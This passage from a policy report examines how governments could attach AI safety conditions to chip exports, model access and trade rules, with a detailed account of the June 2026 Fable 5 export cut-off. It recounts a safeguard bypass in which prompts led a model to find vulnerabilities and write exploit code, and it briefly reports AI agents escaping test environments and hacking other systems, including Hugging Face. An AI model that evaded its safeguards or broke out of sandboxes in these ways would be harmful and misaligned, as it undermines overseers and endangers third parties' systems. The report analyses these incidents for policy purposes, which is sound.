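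Haydn Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement sets a more exact condition. A country could import advanced chips only if an International AI Agency had certified its rules for frontier developers. Those rules could include risk assessments, approval before large training runs, reports on how data centres are using their chips, and checks before a model's release. The proposal comes from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the 2025 paper that also contains the two-grade domestic scheme described earlier.

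Both schemes apply the condition to countries rather than companies. If only one company in a country misbehaved, members would have to either cut off chips to the whole country, including every hospital and university, or do nothing. A careful developer in an uncertified country would also get no chips, whatever it could prove about its own conduct.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* puts the condition in the hardware. Manufacturers would build tamper-resistant modules into their chips and in return could sell them to more countries. The modules would initially enforce only a few rules:

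- For any training run above a compute threshold, set well below the frontier, the chips would produce a signed record of how much computing took place and on which hardware.
- A highly capable model would run only on approved copies, so that nobody could secretly duplicate it.
- The chips would regularly confirm to a licensing authority that they were complying. A chip that missed its check-in would lose some of its capability but would not shut down at once.

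Under the paper's proposal, regional bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN could run the checks, so buyers in poorer countries wouldn't have to depend on American or European inspectors. Officials could renew chip licences in person at sites with no network connection.

According to the paper, these rules would not restrict what anyone trained. A government would learn from them that a large training run had taken place, but not whether the developer tested the model or guarded its weights. The second rule is also far from ready. One system that the paper cites as groundwork was measured with protected programs holding up to 16 kilobytes of data. The weights of a 200-billion-parameter model, at one byte each, take up about 200 gigabytes, more than 10 million times as much.

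A workable licence could combine parts of all these schemes. It would apply to one data-centre operator at a time, like the Diffusion Rule's approvals, and require evidence about the developers that rent from that operator.

### One licence from application to loss of supply

Suppose a Malaysian company wants 20,000 H100s for a data centre it will rent to AI developers. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the site could perform 10^25 operations in about two weeks and 10^26 in under five months. The licence below is invented, but several of its terms come from the American rules.

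1. **Application.** The company submits its purchase order, the address of the site, the names of its owners and a list of expected tenants.
2. **Evidence.** An accredited assessor audits the site's security. Any tenant that wants more than 1,000 chips must also supply a recent safety audit of its own company. Smaller tenants are exempt, because 1,000 chips would take more than nine months to reach 10^25 operations.
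3. **Conditions.** The government approves all 20,000 chips but releases them in four batches of 5,000, six months apart. The operator must record which tenant is using which chips, report thefts and serious accidents within three days, and get permission before it gives another tenant more than 1,000 chips.
4. **Inspection.** Inspectors arrive without notice. They check a sample of serial numbers and compare the billing records with the training runs that tenants have declared.
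5. **Breach.** In the fourth month, inspectors find that one tenant has used 2,000 chips for 60 days without declaring a training run. The operator has 48 hours to suspend it. If it does, the operator keeps its licence, and the tenant can't rent a large block from any licensed operator until it passes another audit.
6. **Loss of supply.** If the operator protects the tenant instead, the government withholds the remaining batches and refuses to license replacements or newer chips.

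At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour (an invented figure), the tenant pays the operator about $35 million a year. The 15,000 chips still to come would earn about $263 million a year if fully rented, so the operator has a strong financial reason to suspend the tenant. After the fourth batch arrives, the government has nothing left to withhold from this order, and the operator's decision depends on how much it wants the next generation of chips.

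Regular check-ins like those *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes would preserve the government's leverage after delivery, because the government could slow down chips that the operator already owns. But the operator might prefer a less powerful chip that a foreign government couldn't slow down.

### Tenants the operator can't supervise

An operator usually doesn't know what its customers are training, and customers with valuable trade secrets will not want it to look. The licence above therefore makes the operator responsible for renting large blocks of computing capacity only to audited developers, and leaves questions about the model to the developer's auditor.

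The Diffusion Rule's ban on very large training runs would have been harder for an operator to apply, because it depended on the total number of operations used to train a model, and a tenant could have done part of the training elsewhere.

A developer could still avoid the audit by renting 900 chips from each of five operators. Training across distant data centres is slower, but a developer that expects to fail the audit may accept the delay. To catch it, the government would have to combine the operators' customer lists and identify tenants with the same owner. The November rule already requires operators to look for Chinese owners behind their customers, so some of the necessary checks will exist anyway.

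### Old chips and smuggled chips

A new licence condition is hard to apply to chips that buyers already own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls this gap tolerable and compares it to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals without covering everything at once. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and none wore out, chips sold before the condition began would make up half the stock after one year and an eighth after three.

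The comparison understates the risk because chips, unlike refrigerators, become more dangerous with age. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third of its previous level each year, as in the earlier example, after three years the same cluster could train a model that would originally have needed 27 times as much compute.

The November rule is meant to cover existing chips by relying on their owners' need for new ones. This should work on a cloud company that plans to expand, but not on a laboratory that already has enough chips. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the Bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable".

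Smuggled chips would carry no safety conditions except those the manufacturer had built into the hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. The total may be much larger. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news item whose only source is the research company SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, that is about a million chips, though it isn't clear how many of them were smuggled.

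Smuggling is a worse problem for a safety condition than these totals suggest, because the developers with the most reason to smuggle are those that would fail an audit. But a condition that a careful Chinese laboratory could meet would let it buy chips legally, which a flat refusal to sell doesn't, so smugglers would lose some customers.

### How long the leverage will last

The limited computing capacity of Chinese data centres is the best evidence that American leverage is still large. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that takes a month on all of Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger, if both sites used their chips equally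 well. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

Chinese developers also seem to value the access they are losing. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent any Nvidia chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). A company facing such a delay might well accept an outside safety audit to avoid it.

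The argument against using this leverage is that it gives every customer a reason to find another supplier. Leicht's warning about dissatisfied customers applies especially to the five countries in the November rule, whose companies now need licences that their American competitors don't. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. This shows how much the customers depended on American chips, but a Chinese supplier could also compete for that business.

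A lead in chips also gives less time than the 7% figure implies. At the rate of progress assumed above for old chips, in about two and a half years Horinger could match what Colossus 2 can train today, without adding any chips. Colossus 2 could train something much better by then, so Horinger's catching up matters more for dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability, such as help with a biological weapon, than for the race to have the best model.

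It is hard to say how much American conditions would speed up China's switch to domestic chips, because Beijing is pursuing it anyway, as its restrictions on H200 imports showed. A safety condition probably wouldn't change that policy much. It could matter more in Malaysia or Brazil, where governments have not yet committed to Chinese chips.

The effect also depends on what access the buyer had before. A safety audit would add a burden for a Brazilian operator that could import chips freely until November, but it would be an improvement for a Chinese developer that is now refused them, if passing it brought access. Safety conditions should therefore encourage substitution least when they replace a ban.

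The current rules may be making Chinese training runs harder to observe. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move their training to China and use overseas data centres mainly to run finished models. The United States could require inspections of a training run in Malaysia because the chips' owner needs American licences, but it has no such leverage over a run on Huawei's chips in Inner Mongolia. Since the Bureau reviews the new licences case by case, it could approve a rental to a Chinese developer on condition that an independent auditor monitors the training run. The developer would get computing power it can't easily replace, and the United States would learn something about a model it otherwise couldn't inspect. But the same computing power could help a military rival, which is why the restrictions exist, and no safety audit would remove that objection.

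## Attaching safety conditions to model access

A government can also set conditions on access to finished models. The United States did this as a supplier in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from two models made by an American company. The EU does it as a buyer, by setting rules for every developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe.

### The June 2026 cut-off

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two versions with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic considered the model's hacking capabilities too dangerous for general release, so it gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for harmful cybersecurity work.

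Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

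At 1 p.m. on 12 June, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic did not comply, and at 5.21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The National Security Agency, which was using Mythos, was also affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

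### What the bypass showed

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of the bypass. The Amazon researchers used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

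Moonshot is a Chinese company, so cutting off foreigners' access to Fable 5 did not deny China this ability. The tests were Anthropic's own, but outside experts broadly agreed with its view. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter supporting the company, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company thinks no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that holding every developer to that standard would essentially halt new releases. Outside testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands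 of hours before release. None had found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once.

### The government's reasons

In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the government based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

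Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic over who was getting access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable's release.

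The government hasn't published its evaluation. If officials found something worse than the Amazon researchers did, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't cover it. But Anthropic spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with officials and still said the bypass exposed only routine defensive work.

### How access came back

Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, which let listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. He kept the right to change the list at any time. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 100 organisations regained access, compared with about 200 that had been using Mythos earlier in the month. Fable 5 stayed offline.

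Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic passes these to a less capable model.

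A 99% block rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in the dispute, lists three commitments behind the settlement. Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The government can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and gives Anthropic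 no right to a hearing or an appeal.

### Whether API access is an export

US export law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without public consultation. The law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The legal dispute is over whether a developer "releases" technology when its model answers a foreigner's question.

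Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might be controlling:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But API customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
- **The outputs.** Export law covers information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, which could include attack code that a model writes. Just Security gives the example of a foreign user who gets a model to write code for a missile guidance system.
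- **Any use of the model.** This is the broadest reading and the hardest to defend, although Lutnick's letter seems to depend on it.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Bureau's past opinions on cloud computing also exempt software used over a network, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives' remote access bill also implies that the Bureau needs more authority from Congress.

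The government could reply that giving customers access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because they can copy the model by collecting its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this, because the law treats a similar case differently. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States doesn't cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

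The order's worldwide scope is also hard to justify. The regulation Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users in particular countries, but he applied it to every foreigner. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' hacking abilities give the government's concern a factual basis.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It had built its platform around Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped the case once access returned. The case ended without a ruling on whether API access is an export, so the next developer to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

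Congress could settle the question. Besides the bill on remote access, American Action Forum describes a proposed ENFORCE Act, which would let the Bureau require licences for exporting AI systems that may threaten national security. The Act could also let the Bureau require American AI laboratories to carry out security checks, which would be much closer to a safety condition.

### How much of this was about safety

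The episode looks partly like the graded access described earlier. The government acted on evidence about a safeguard, the developer improved the safeguard, and a government body tested the improvement. Access then returned in stages.

The licence requirement depended on the user's nationality, not on the developer's safety practice. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost it. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, also became available again first. This order makes sense if the government mainly cared who the users were, because it could vet 100 organisations but not the general public.

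If CAISI found even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, the version the government cut off might have passed the same test. The new classifier fixed one bypass, and Anthropic's promises of future cooperation may have mattered as much to the settlement as that fix.

The government was also inconsistent. It did not restrict the other models that could write the same exploit. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Christopher Padilla, a former export control official, wrote on LinkedIn that the bureau that stopped Fable also lets companies sell advanced chips to China for a share of the revenue. Some people suspected a grudge because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models.

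Soon afterwards, at the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 approved organisations. According to the law firm Steptoe, the list was not public and had no application process. An organisation that wanted the model therefore couldn't find out what it had to prove.

### What a published standard would have changed

On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the missing rules. Among other things, they asked whether other public models had the same capability, what evidence the government had relied on, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what would get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A published standard would have answered most of these questions in advance.

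It would also have needed a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. On 30 June, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The table applies them to the Amazon bypass. The ratings are rough estimates based on Anthropic's description, not the company's own scores.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon bypass |
| --- | --- | --- |
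| Capability gain | The user can do much more than with existing tools | Low, since eight other models wrote the same exploit |
| Breadth | The technique works for many kinds of attack | Low, since it exposed one kind of behaviour |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little effort | Uncertain, since the prompt was simple but the flaws were minor |
| Discoverability | Other people can easily find the technique | Probably high, since it involved asking the model to fix flaws in code |

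The proposal didn't explain how to combine the scores, and the choice of method can change the rating. A government that averaged them might rate the Amazon bypass as moderate. If it treated capability gain as a precondition, it would rate the bypass as minor, because an easily discovered technique adds little danger when weaker models offer the same capability. Developers have an interest in a lenient standard, so the government should have the final say.

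Under such a standard, the government would have had to compare Fable with its competitors before acting, and then either leave Fable online or restrict GPT-5.5 as well. Anthropic would have known what to fix and which test it had to pass to end the restriction.

A standard would not have resolved the factual disagreement, and a government facing a real emergency can't wait months for a hearing. The government could keep the power to act within hours, but each order would expire after, say, 14 days unless the government gave the developer its evidence and an independent panel agreed. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

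The administration has chosen a more secretive approach. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the threshold for those models is classified. Secrecy is partly justified, since a list of the hacking abilities that worry officials could help attackers. But the government could publish the procedure and show the tests to developers in confidence. The scheme is also less voluntary than it sounds. Kessler told Congress that the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers don't take part.

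### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act binds any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Every such developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also document the model and explain it to companies that build on it. Article 55 of the Act adds four duties for models with systemic risk, which are mainly those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP:

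- Evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would.
- Assess and reduce serious risks at EU level.
- Record serious incidents and report them.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific commitments. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a developer that has signed the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks. It must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, which range from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Developers can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

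Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its API or source code, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the sale of a model or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion.

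A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model, so the Act relies heavily on companies' assessments of their own products. China is stricter on this point. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) notes that developers there must pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the public.

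### The reported investigations

The Commission may soon use its new powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The companies would have a serious defence in the Act's exemption for research and development before a model's release. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks that arise from the "development" of models with systemic risk, as well as from their sale and use. The Commission could argue that a company already selling such models must handle its later ones safely too.

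The outcome matters for a border measure because, if the Commission's argument succeeds, the EU can use access to its market to influence how a foreign laboratory tests unreleased models. If the exemption applies, the Act's gap for internal models remains.

### Why the AI Act is not a border adjustment

CBAM offsets a carbon cost that steelmakers pay for producing in Europe. The AI Act's obligations instead apply to developers who sell a model in Europe, wherever they made it. France's Mistral and America's OpenAI have the same obligations for the same kind of model, so the EU has no cost difference to offset. This equal treatment also makes the Act easier to defend under world trade law.

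The Act is therefore an admission standard, like the safety rules for toys or cars. A developer can't pay to avoid the obligations, and following similar rules at home doesn't reduce them. An American company that has published a safety framework under California law can reuse the work, but it still has to satisfy the Commission.

For model access, a standard of this kind can do most of what an AI version of CBAM would do, without putting a price on safety. But it doesn't level competition outside Europe. If a European developer and a careless foreign rival both want customers in Brazil, the rival can avoid the EU's rules by staying out of Europe, while the European company probably can't give up its home market.

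### Weights that anyone can download

Neither the American nor the European approach works well once a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them or keep users from removing the safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard in the EU, the United States, China or the UK for deciding when a developer should publish an advanced model. It proposes tying the degree of openness to the results of a risk assessment.

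*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites a July report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier. A safety condition on a closed model therefore delays the spread of a dangerous ability more than it prevents it. A three-month audit would use up about half of the closed models' lead, though defenders can use the delay to repair their software.

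The AI Act covers open models with systemic risk. The Commission could fine the developer and order European companies to stop offering the model, but it couldn't delete copies already downloaded. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP model in the earlier declaration, that threshold is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Removing safeguards takes far less compute, so a company could generally do it without taking on those duties.

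American export law has mostly not restricted open models. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights excluded them, as the law firm King & Spalding explains. Tech Policy Press argues that safety reviews should cover open models and that any that fail should be banned, but acknowledges that many people think a ban is impossible to enforce.

A ban would also take useful tools away from defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the material. It instead used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own computers. According to Uren, this let the company finish in hours work that would normally have taken days.

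### Copying a model through its outputs

A competitor without access to a model's weights can still ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The classifiers that guard the original model stay on its developer's servers, so the new model doesn't have them unless the competitor adds its own.

Customer checks help only a little, because someone distilling a model can spread their questions over many accounts. If 10,000 accounts each sent 100 questions, they would collect a million answers a day, and each account would look like an ordinary customer's. To detect this, the developer would have to spot the pattern across accounts.

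In July 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and Bessent threatened sanctions. Uren doubts that distillation explains most of Moonshot's progress, and cites two AI experts who agree, one of them at OpenAI. CEPA reports that more than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter that distinguishes distillation, which it calls common practice, from unlawful copying. If the companies are right, punishing all distillation would also hit ordinary research, and if Uren is right, a government that stopped distillation completely would still face capable foreign models.

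### Resold access

An approved customer can pass its access on to someone the government would have refused. The developer then sees only requests from a company it trusts, though the real user may be a criminal abroad. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that attackers were already using illicitly resold access to models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

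Lawful resale creates a milder version of the problem. Anthropic sells Fable 5 both directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and thousands of software companies build products on other developers' models. A government could require resellers to verify large customers, keep records and cut off anyone the developer had banned. There would be too many small customers to check thoroughly, so the developer would still need safeguards that work on anonymous users.

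### Where controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on open models, but only at the right chokepoints. The best opportunity is probably before the developer publishes the model, while it still has the only copy. A government could require a safety test at that point and enforce the requirement against a developer that needs chips from that country or wants to sell to customers there.

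Running the largest models takes a lot of hardware, even after their weights are published. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at least 25 chips are needed just to hold the weights. Few people have that many at home, so most users would go to a data centre. A government could require data centres to check their customers and refuse to run models that had failed a safety test.

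At the earlier rental price of $2 per chip per hour, those 25 chips would cost only $50 an hour. The American rule on remote access starts at about 760 H100s, so it would not apply to a customer this small. A much lower threshold would cover many universities and start-ups as well, and users could avoid it by compressing the model or switching to a smaller one.

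## Recognising other countries' rules and staying within trade law

If a foreign steelmaker has already paid for its emissions at home, CBAM reduces the charge at the EU border, so the EU has to decide which foreign climate policies count as payment. A government that attached safety conditions to trade in AI would have to make a similar decision about foreign safety laws, and world trade law limits how it could do so.

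### Which climate policies earn a credit

CBAM credits carbon taxes and emissions trading systems, and little else. *Accounting for Carbon Pricing in Third Countries* (Boute, 2024) sets out the conditions. A foreign government must have created the price by law and must charge it on greenhouse gas emissions. The producer must have paid it, so free allowances earn no credit, and someone independent of both the importer and the foreign government must certify the payment. A coal tax earns no credit, even though it discourages emissions, because it falls on the fuel. Nor does a legal limit on emissions, because the producer pays no price under it.

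The detailed rules of November 2026, which Haas describes, also require the foreign scheme to cover both exports and goods sold at home. Otherwise a government could tax only the steel bound for Europe and collect money that would have gone to the EU. The recognised schemes include those of China, India, South Korea, Turkey and the UK. To claim the price it actually paid, a producer completes the Commission's electronic template and attaches payment records, allowance transactions and details of any compensation. A certifier must then give reasonable assurance that the claim is correct. An importer with verified emissions data can avoid this work by using the Commission's default carbon price.

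A country can also avoid CBAM entirely by linking its carbon market to the EU's, as Switzerland has done. The CBAM regulation requires such a country to charge its carbon price without any rebates beyond those the EU allows.

The table shows how much the type of policy matters. Each of three foreign mills initially emits 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and spends €40 per tonne of steel on its own country's climate policy. The figures are invented and assume a certificate price of €75 and no free allocation.

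| Policy at home | Cost at home | CBAM charge | Total per tonne of steel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon tax of €20 per tonne of CO2 | €40 | €110 | €150 |
| Coal tax that costs the mill the same amount | €40 | €150 | €190 |
| Emission standard that cuts emissions to 1.6 tonnes | €40 | €120 | €160 |

An EU mill that emits 2 tonnes would pay €150, the same as the mill under the carbon tax. The mill under the emission standard recovers €30 of its €40 because it has fewer emissions to pay for, but the mill that pays the coal tax recovers nothing.

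### Whether the difference is discriminatory

Critics argue that CBAM pushes other countries to copy the EU's climate policy even where a different policy would suit them better. Many developing countries lack the institutions to run a carbon market but tax fuel heavily. Boute thinks these critics are right about fuel taxes and mostly wrong about emission standards.

He argues that CBAM already takes account of emission standards indirectly, because importers can declare the lower emissions that a standard produced. He accepts that this doesn't cover the whole cost of complying. But there is no established method for converting an emission standard into a price per tonne of CO2, so the EU has a good reason not to try.

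The EU can't use that excuse for fuel taxes, because the OECD already calculates "effective carbon rates" for 71 countries, which combine fuel taxes with carbon taxes and allowance prices, and the World Bank has published a similar method. Boute proposes that the EU credit foreign fuel taxes after subtracting the fuel taxes its own producers pay. If a foreign mill paid the equivalent of €20 per tonne of CO2 in fuel taxes and an EU mill paid €5, the foreign mill would get credit for €15 per tonne.

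He also wants the EU to count fossil fuel subsidies. At present a government could charge its steelmakers €20 per tonne of CO2 and subsidise their coal by the same amount. CBAM would probably still credit the €20, because the subsidy doesn't reduce the carbon price itself.

An AI regulator couldn't use Boute's answer about emission standards. The EU doesn't need to study India's rules for steel plants, because the plants' measured emissions already reflect them. But no test of a model reliably shows whether its home country's safety law made it less dangerous, so the regulator would have to judge the law itself and how well the country enforces it.

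### What would count as an equivalent safety regime

CBAM's conditions for a foreign carbon price suggest some conditions for a foreign safety law:

- **It is binding.** Voluntary commitments would not count, however many companies had signed them.
- **It covers the home market.** A government that inspected only the models its developers sold abroad would leave the rest of their work unchecked, including models they use internally.
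- **The government enforces it.** This corresponds to CBAM's requirement that the producer has effectively paid the carbon price. Evidence could include inspections, fines and releases that the regulator delayed.
- **It has no hidden exemptions.** A waiver for a favoured national company is like a rebate on a carbon tax.

Recognition could also be partial. If a developer's home country required fast incident reports but no outside testing, the importing country could accept copies of the reports and still require outside testing.

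California's SB 53 contains a clause of this kind. The state's emergency services office can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule then meets California's reporting duty by following it. The clause covers only incident reports and federal rules, but a government could write a similar one for foreign laws.

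The EU's experience with privacy law shows that recognition can also be lost. Companies can send personal data freely to countries whose protection the Commission has judged adequate. The EU's highest court struck down the Commission's decision on the United States in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, largely because of American surveillance powers. Thousands of companies had to find another legal basis for their transfers. A government that recognised a foreign AI law should therefore say in advance how long developers would have to adjust if it withdrew recognition.

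### Certifying whole countries

The scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 would replace these separate decisions with a single international one. It would work like this:

1. Governments create an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law and regulates its own developers.
3. The organisation examines each country's law and enforcement, and certifies the country if they are good enough. It doesn't certify companies or individual AI projects.
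4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
5. Members also restrict exports of the inputs to AI, such as specialised chips, to uncertified countries.
6. A country may have to adopt both trade restrictions to earn its own certificate. Each new member would then add to the pressure on countries that stayed out.

Aviation already works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines. The United States checks foreign aviation regulators against the same standards, and if a country fails, its airlines can't add flights to the US.

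The main attraction for AI is that international inspectors would examine a regulator's work rather than a laboratory's. An American or Chinese developer would have to show its training methods only to its own government, which would ease the fear of spying. But the rest of the world would then have to trust that government, which may want to protect its developers.

The import ban is the least practical part. A carmaker might use an uncertified country's model to help design a door, and customs officers could not detect this by inspecting the car. CBAM avoids this problem by applying only to goods on a list of customs codes. An AI version could start with direct sales of model access and add other products later.

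The scheme also needs the United States to join. If it stayed out, members would have to give up most of the best models and persuade other chip suppliers to act without it.

### Three candidates for a common standard

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice look like the start of a common standard. New York has opened registration for the developers its law will cover, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

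| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Voluntary, but helps signatories show they comply with the AI Act |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission |
| Developers with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Any size |
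| Safety framework | Published | Published | Sent to the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside testing before release | Developer describes any it uses | Developer describes any it uses | Expected, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

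All three expect a large developer to write down how it manages severe risks, protect its model weights and report serious incidents. A company could meet much of this by keeping one set of documents and reporting incidents by the shortest deadline that applies to it.

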